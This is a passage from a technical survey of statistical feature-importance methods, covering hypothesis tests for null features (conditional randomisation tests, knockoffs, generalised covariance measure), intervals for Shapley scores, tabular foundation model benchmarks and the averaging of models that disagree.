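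The method was given the correct graph in these simulations, and Parafita and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to errors in the graph. For two real datasets, they drew plausible graphs themselves. Hour of the day ranked highest for hourly bicycle rentals, and high blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index (BMI) ranked highest for diabetes. The researchers present both rankings only as illustrations.

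In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe studied distortion by common effects by generating 3,000 random linear systems and comparing one feature's regression coefficient with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, but setting its value by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. They did not need to know the causal graph in advance, because an algorithm can infer it from data when the relations are linear and the noise is not normal.

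They also simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with BMI, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. BMI and diabetes both affect two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values had the wrong sign, as if a high BMI lowered the risk, because a high BMI, like breakfast in the earlier example, can explain a high reading without diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley values stayed closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's own association with the target protein, PKA. This is weaker evidence because an analysis of one protein at a time would match those associations perfectly, and nobody knows the correct scores. Martin and Haufe also computed both sets of values from data they simulated with models fitted to a published graph, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes in the graph.

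## Reading scores from finite data

A null feature can have a population score of exactly zero, but its estimate from a sample is almost never exactly zero. A researcher who computes LOCO for the null feature $X_2$ in a sample from PROXY might get 0.003 or $-0.002$ and must decide whether that number is compatible with a true value of zero.

Statisticians treat this decision as a test of the hypothesis that the feature is null. The test rejects the hypothesis if the data would be very unusual if the hypothesis were true. The test's level is the highest false positive rate it allows, usually 5%. Its power is the probability that it detects a feature that is not null.

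### No test works for every population

Marginal independence is easy to test. The researcher measures the association between feature and target, shuffles the feature 999 times, and checks whether the real association is unusually strong compared with the shuffled ones. If feature and target are independent, the real order of the values is as likely as any shuffled order, so the false-positive rate is correct in every population and at every sample size.

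*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no such test exists for conditional independence when the features are continuous. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% in every population where $X_j$ is null, then its power is at most 5% in every population where $X_j$ is not null. Rejecting at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would do as well. The theorem holds for every sample size, so collecting more data does not help.

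The proof hides one feature in the late digits of another. Suppose a case has $x_1 = 0.31$ and $x_2 = 0.725418$, both cut off after a fixed number of digits. Append the digits of $x_1$ to $x_2$ to get $0.72541831$, and do the same for every case. The data have hardly changed, so a test that often rejected before will still often reject. But $x_2$ now determines $x_1$, so $X_1$ is null and every rejection is a false positive. The full proof uses binary digits, adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous, and handles tests that are sensitive to tiny changes in the data.

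The theorem requires the other features to be continuous. If the only other feature is whether the day falls on a weekend, the researcher can test for independence separately on weekends and weekdays and combine the results. With many discrete features, though, most combinations of values would have too few cases to test.

Every useful test must therefore exclude some populations in which the feature is null. In the hidden-digit population, no model trained on a realistic sample would recover $x_1$ from $x_2$. Some methods exclude this population by assuming that the researcher knows how $X_j$ is distributed given the other features. Others assume that trained models' predictions are close enough to optimal.

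| Method | Hypothesis tested | What the researcher must know or estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO interval with separate data | LOCO is zero | two models whose errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ | false-positive rate in large samples |
| Conditional predictive impact | the trained model predicts no better with the real feature than with a substitute | a valid sampler for the substitute | false-positive rate in large samples, or in any sample with a sign-flipping test |
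| Conditional and holdout randomisation tests | the feature is null | the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features | false-positive rate in any sample |
| Model-X knockoffs | each feature is null | the joint distribution of the features | false discovery rate in any sample |
| Generalised covariance measure | the feature is null | regressions of $X_j$ and $Y$ on the other features | false-positive rate in large samples |
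| Semi-knockoffs | the feature is null | how to redraw $X_j$ with and without using the target | false-positive and false discovery rates in any sample |

Researchers usually estimate the distributions in this table from the same kind of data, which makes the guarantees for "any sample" approximate.

### Why ordinary intervals fail at zero

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. It relies on the estimate having an approximately normal error, and for LOCO and PFI this breaks down at zero. A linear model shows why. Suppose we estimate LOCO as $\hat\beta_j^2v$, where $v$ is the variance of $X_j$ given the other features, which we take as known. If $\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + \delta$, the error is

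$$\hat\beta_j^2v - \beta_j^2v = 2\beta_j\delta v + \delta^2v.$$

When $\beta_j$ is not zero, the term $2\beta_j\delta v$ dominates in large samples. It is approximately normal and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. When $\beta_j = 0$, this first-order term vanishes and leaves only $\delta^2v$, which is never negative and shrinks like $1/n$. The usual standard error comes from the first-order term, so it is wrong in this case. Dividing the estimate by it gives half the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject only about once in 1,000 samples.

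Other calculations err in the opposite direction. A common shortcut for PFI is to apply a t-test to the changes in loss across test cases, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite work by Chamma and colleagues in which this test produced too many false positives, especially under high correlation. In PROXY, a fitted linear regression gives the null feature $X_2$ a small non-zero coefficient, so shuffling $X_2$ increases the model's error. The t-test detects this increase even though it is not evidence about the population. With equally large training and test samples and a single shuffle, $X_2$ is significant in about 10% of samples. The rate would be about 33% if the correlation between the features were 0.9 instead of 0.6.

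For LOCO, the loss differences of a null feature disappear when both models are optimal, because the models then make the same predictions. With trained models, the difference between their errors remains and can have either sign. Lei and colleagues proposed a test that compares the two models' losses case by case and is valid in finite samples, but its hypothesis concerns the two trained models. A forest trained without the day of the week may predict bicycle rentals worse than one trained with it even if the day is a null feature, so a significant result would be correct for the forests but misleading about the population.

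Williamson and colleagues solve the problem of vanishing variation by evaluating the two models on separate data. Each estimated loss then has its own sampling error, so the difference stays approximately normal even when the true difference is zero. However, splitting the data greatly reduces the test's power. For example, with normal noise of variance 1, nearly optimal models, and 5,000 test cases split evenly between them, the standard error is about 0.04, and a feature needs a LOCO of about 0.066 to have an even chance of detection at the 5% level. If both models used all 5,000 cases, a LOCO of 0.002 would be enough.

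A less wasteful remedy keeps the shared data and adds to the estimated variance, so that the interval does not become too narrow when the true importance is zero. For CFI, Reyero Lobo and colleagues combine such a correction with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. The resulting test controls false positives in large samples without assuming a normal error, but it is cautious.

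Both remedies still need good models. Williamson and colleagues require the models' errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a rate at which halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, doubt that flexible models meet this requirement. For a large neural network with $d$ features, the error can shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With the 12 bicycle features, halving it could then take more than 16,000 times as much data, unless the relation has a simpler structure that the network can use. At such a slow rate, model error would be the main source of the interval's error, and the interval's width would not reflect it.

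### Tests that redraw the feature

CFI offers a way around these difficulties, because a null feature has a CFI of exactly zero for any trained model. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, turn this property into a test, which they call the conditional predictive impact:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. In the other part, replace the feature's values with synthetic copies (knockoffs).
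3. For each case $i$, subtract the loss with the real value from the loss with the substitute, which gives a difference $\Delta_i$.
4. Divide the average of the $\Delta_i$ by its standard error, and reject if the result is large compared to a t-distribution.

For a null feature, the real value and its substitute are interchangeable, so each $\Delta_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can therefore replace the t-test with one that randomly flips the signs of the $\Delta_i$ many times and compares the observed average with the averages after flipping. This test is valid even in small samples if the substitutes come from the right distribution. Failing to reject is weaker evidence than rejecting, because the model may not have learned to use the feature. In the earlier example with $Y = X_1^2 + e$ and the model $x_1$, the test has no power to detect $X_1$.

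The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this dependence on one trained model by retraining:

1. Choose any statistic that measures how important $X_j$ appears, such as its score in a newly trained model, and compute it on the real data.
2. Redraw the whole column $X_j$ from its distribution given the other features, and recompute the statistic, including any training.
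3. Repeat this $K$ times.
4. If $r$ of the redrawn datasets give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + r)/(K + 1)$.

Under the hypothesis, the real column is another draw from the same distribution, so its rank among the $K + 1$ columns is random. This holds for any model, although a poor model reduces the test's power. The drawback is that the test requires a lot of computation. If the data scientist tests 12 features at an overall level of 5% and divides the level equally, a feature is significant only if its p-value is at most $0.05/12$. A p-value that small requires at least 239 redraws per feature, so she would have to train 2,868 models on redrawn data.

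Tansey and colleagues reduce this computation with the holdout randomisation test. It trains one model on part of the data, then redraws the feature only in the held-out part and compares the model's losses. The guarantee is the same, but holding out data lowers the power.

Model-X knockoffs test all the features together. The researcher generates a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ for every feature, such that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also carry no information about the target beyond what the real features contain. She trains a single model on the real features and the knockoffs, and computes $W_j$, the importance of $X_j$ minus that of its knockoff. For a null feature, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the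 large positive values are false. She selects the features with $W_j \geq t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q.$$

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, at or below $q$.

Watson and Wright point out that this procedure needs many features and gives no confidence interval for any of them. With $q = 0.1$, the inequality can hold only if at least ten features pass the threshold. In the bicycle data, the year, season, month and day of the week are exact functions of the number of days. Their knockoffs must therefore equal the real values, and their $W_j$ is zero for any measure that treats a feature and its knockoff alike. At most eight features can pass, so the method can't select any features at $q = 0.1$.

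Reyero Lobo and colleagues proposed semi-knockoffs in 2026. The method redraws a feature twice, once using only the other features and once using the target as well. If the feature is null, the target adds no information and both redraws have the same distribution. A difference in the model's performance between the two redraws is therefore evidence of conditional dependence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the method controls both error rates in finite samples. Shah and Peters's theorem implies that this control cannot hold for every continuous population, so the quality of the redraws matters as much here as for the other methods.

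### Testing with two regressions

Researchers may find it easier to predict a feature than to model its whole distribution. Shah and Peters designed the generalised covariance measure for this situation:

1. Regress $Y$ on $X_{-j}$, and $X_j$ on $X_{-j}$.
2. For each case, multiply the two residuals to get a product $R_i$.
3. Divide the average of the products by their standard deviation, and multiply by $\sqrt n$.
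4. Reject if the result is unusually far from zero for a standard normal variable.

The test has the right false-positive rate in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$ and some milder conditions hold. An accurate regression for $X_j$ can therefore compensate for a less accurate one for the target.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the products affects how often the test wrongly rejects. In an example by Shah and Peters, $X = ZN_X$ and $Y = ZN_Y$, where $Z$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent standard normal variables. $X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$, but both vary more when $Z$ is far from zero. A test for any dependence between the residuals would wrongly reject conditional independence. The usual test for partial correlation would also reject too often, in about 26% of large samples at a nominal level of 5%, because it uses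 a variance of 1 for the products when the true variance is 3.

However, the test can detect a feature only if its covariance with the target, given the other features, is non-zero on average. This average is 0.64 for $X_1$ in PROXY and $-0.384$ for $X_2$ in SUPPRESSOR, so the test can detect both. In INTERACTION, the covariance of $X_1$ and $Y$ is $+1$ when $X_2 = 1$ and $-1$ when $X_2 = -1$, and the average is zero. The test therefore has no useful power to detect either feature, although each has a LOCO of 1. It also can't detect a feature that affects only the spread of the target.

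### Software and the choice of target

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that implements PFI, CFI, relative importance, LOCO and both versions of SAGE. The package can redraw features using normal distributions, two tree-based methods or knockoffs. It also includes the conditional predictive impact and the case-by-case test for LOCO. In the manual, *Package 'xplainfi'*, Burk (2026) recommends the sign-flipping version of the conditional predictive impact and warns that its guarantee requires a single split into training and test data. Cross-validation can make the test unreliable because the training sets overlap.

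The package also offers Nadeau and Bengio's (2003) corrected t-test for scores from repeated splits. The scores are not independent because the splits share data, so the correction increases the estimated variance. With 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training, it nearly doubles the standard error. Burk and colleagues describe the test's target as learner importance, which is how much models from a given algorithm rely on the feature when they train on samples of this size. If the algorithm regularly uses a null feature at that sample size, the test can correctly find a non-zero learner importance. The result also applies to the population only if the algorithm is close to optimal.

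Testing many features makes a false positive more likely. If all 12 bicycle features were null and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling this chance in confirmatory studies. In exploratory work, they consider it enough to control the false discovery rate.

### Intervals for Shapley scores

xplainfi can apply the corrected t-test to SAGE scores too. Covert and colleagues based a different kind of interval on the variation between random feature orders, but Burk and colleagues leave it out because nobody has established how often it contains the true value. Two papers from 2026 propose intervals for Shapley scores with different targets.

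Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the population mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, with marginal averaging. Substituting a trained model for $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ would bias the estimate too much for a valid interval unless the model's error shrank faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which flexible models cannot achieve. They therefore add one term that corrects for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another that corrects for errors in the model. For the mean absolute value, they also replace the absolute value function, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. The resulting intervals are useful for measuring an importance that is clearly non-zero. For the mean squared value, the first-order variation again vanishes when the importance is zero, so the problem of identifying null features remains.

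*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) estimates scores for a fixed or fitted prediction function. The scores use conditional averaging to divide the variance of the model's predictions among the features, and they don't use the true target. In one simulation, the model is $2x_1 + x_3$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8. $X_2$ has a true score of 1.28 although the model ignores it. With 500 cases, the interval for this score excluded zero in all 60 repetitions. An interval for the version with marginal averaging, whose true value is zero, excluded zero in 5% of them. A significant conditional score therefore doesn't show that a feature adds information beyond the other features, even if the model is perfect.

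With independent features and 500 cases, Gnasso's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions. But when two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data did not fix this, because the calculated standard error was too small. For highly correlated features, Gnasso recommends a joint score for the group or a standard error from resampling.

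Gnasso's theorem doesn't apply when a feature's score is zero, because it assumes that the scores of individual cases vary. In a simulation with 80 repetitions, the test still rejected the null hypothesis for an irrelevant feature 5% of the time. The random draws used for conditional averaging probably supplied the missing variation. In each of two datasets, on concrete strength and Californian house prices, all eight features were significant even after correction for multiple tests. Almost any feature linked to a relevant one has a non-zero conditional Shapley score, so this result is little help in identifying redundant features.

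van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, also test importance within a trained model. They study 845 patients with colorectal cancer and object that leaving genes out of a model understates their role if the genes act through the state of the disease. Their Shapley average uses only orders in which the genes come before the disease state, so the genes receive credit for information that the disease state passes on. Any causal reading of the scores depends on that assumed order.

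### How well estimates identify null features

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared twelve estimators in the ten-feature simulation mentioned earlier, in which neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target is $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$. They trained gradient boosting models on 5,000 cases and repeated the experiment at least 50 times. For the null feature they plotted, only conditional SAGE, its single-feature version and LOCI gave scores above zero. Scores from PFI, CFI, LOCO and marginal SAGE were near zero. For a relevant feature, methods with the same estimand gave similar scores, whether they refitted the model or redrew the feature. The conclusions were similar with smaller samples and with three other types of model.

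The equation for the target gives the null feature $X_2$ a population LOCI of about 2.5, compared to 0.63 for the relevant feature $X_7$, so the null feature's high scores are not estimation errors. The near-zero scores are more informative, because they show that the trained models made little use of a null feature at this level of correlation. However, the target as defined contains no noise, which makes it easier for models to avoid using null features. The plots show only how the scores vary between repetitions and don't provide a threshold that a researcher with one dataset could use.

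In a larger study, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether newer models recover importance more accurately. They compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and a penalised linear regression. Tabular foundation models are neural networks already trained on many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training.

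The 48 simulated designs combined 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 features, three levels of correlation up to 0.9, and four kinds of target. Some relevant features had a correlated partner that shared their effect, and others had a proxy like $X_2$ in PROXY. In the interaction design, the target was a sum of products, so every feature had a true LOCI of zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each design 50 times and compared the estimates with exact population values. They computed conditional SAGE only for the designs with 10 features.

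| Average result | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCI, nonlinear target: accuracy in selecting relevant features (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| LOCI, interactions: total size of scores that should be zero, relative to the target's variance | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.7 to 6.5 |
| LOCO, interactions: error in relative importance | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044 to 0.058 |
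| Conditional SAGE, nonlinear target: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| Interactions: avoidable prediction error, relative to the target's variance | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40 to 0.55 |

The foundation models did clearly better than the boosted trees for LOCI, usually somewhat better for LOCO and about equally well for conditional SAGE. The advantage for LOCI may be partly artificial, because the researchers tuned the boosted trees on all the features and reused the settings for models with a single feature, which can cause severe overfitting. Better predictions did not always lead to better feature selection. With 1,000 cases, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and interactions, the boosted trees scored 0.75 on average for selecting features by LOCO, compared to 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2.

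The study measured selection assuming that the number of relevant features was known. If ten features had non-zero true scores, the ten features that each method scored highest were selected. This tests whether relevant features rank above null ones. A researcher with real data doesn't know the number of relevant features, and a good ranking alone doesn't show how many to select.

### Good models that disagree

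Models with nearly the same accuracy can give a feature quite different scores, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. One response is to train several models and combine them. Paillard and colleagues ask whether to average the models' importance scores or to average their predictions and then score the combined model. The two methods give different results because the loss is not linear in the predictions.

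They recommend averaging the predictions. Let $f_1, \dots, f_B$ be the models, $\bar f$ their average, and $\mathcal{E}(f)$ the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Under squared loss,

$$\mathcal{E}(\bar f) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^B \mathcal{E}(f_b) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^B \mathbb{E}\left[(f_b(X) - \bar f(X))^2\right].$$

The more the models disagree, the more their average improves on them. If ten models have independent errors with mean zero and an excess loss of 0.10 each, their average has an excess loss of 0.01. Averaging the ten models' importance scores instead makes the final score less variable, but each model still has an excess loss of 0.10. Paillard and colleagues report that averaging the models also gave more accurate importance estimates on standard test problems and on protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large British health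 study.

Their argument is strong for estimating the loss of one model, but LOCO is a difference between two losses. If the full and reduced models both have an excess loss of 0.10, the errors cancel. If averaging lowers the excess loss to 0.02 for the full model and 0.05 for the reduced model, both models are better, but LOCO is 0.03 too high. Averaging should usually help because it makes large errors in either model less likely, but the inequality alone doesn't guarantee a better LOCO estimate.

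Averaging also can't resolve disagreement that comes from the population. In TWO-BLOCK, one optimal rule gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ PFI scores of 0.5 and 0, and another gives 0 and 0.5. Averaging the scores gives 0.25 for each feature, and averaging the rules gives 0.125. Both results are nonzero even though both features are null. The disagreement is more informative than either average because it shows that either feature can replace the other.

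For this reason, some researchers compare the scores of many good models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes 1,000 well-fitting logistic regressions on simulated data with 1,000 strongly correlated features. Feature 599 replaced feature 600 among the important features, with a similar score, which suggests the two are nearly interchangeable. A researcher who looked only at the best model could easily miss this.

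Such a collection is useful only if its models predict well. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares permutation importance across models from several classes. On one task, but not the others, the scores agreed across these models. A separate collection of decision trees for the same task included some that predicted worse than a constant prediction, and some of their scores were negative. Even when all the models predict well, the range of their scores is not a confidence interval. The models may have been trained on the same sample and share its chance patterns, so close agreement doesn't rule out a false discovery.
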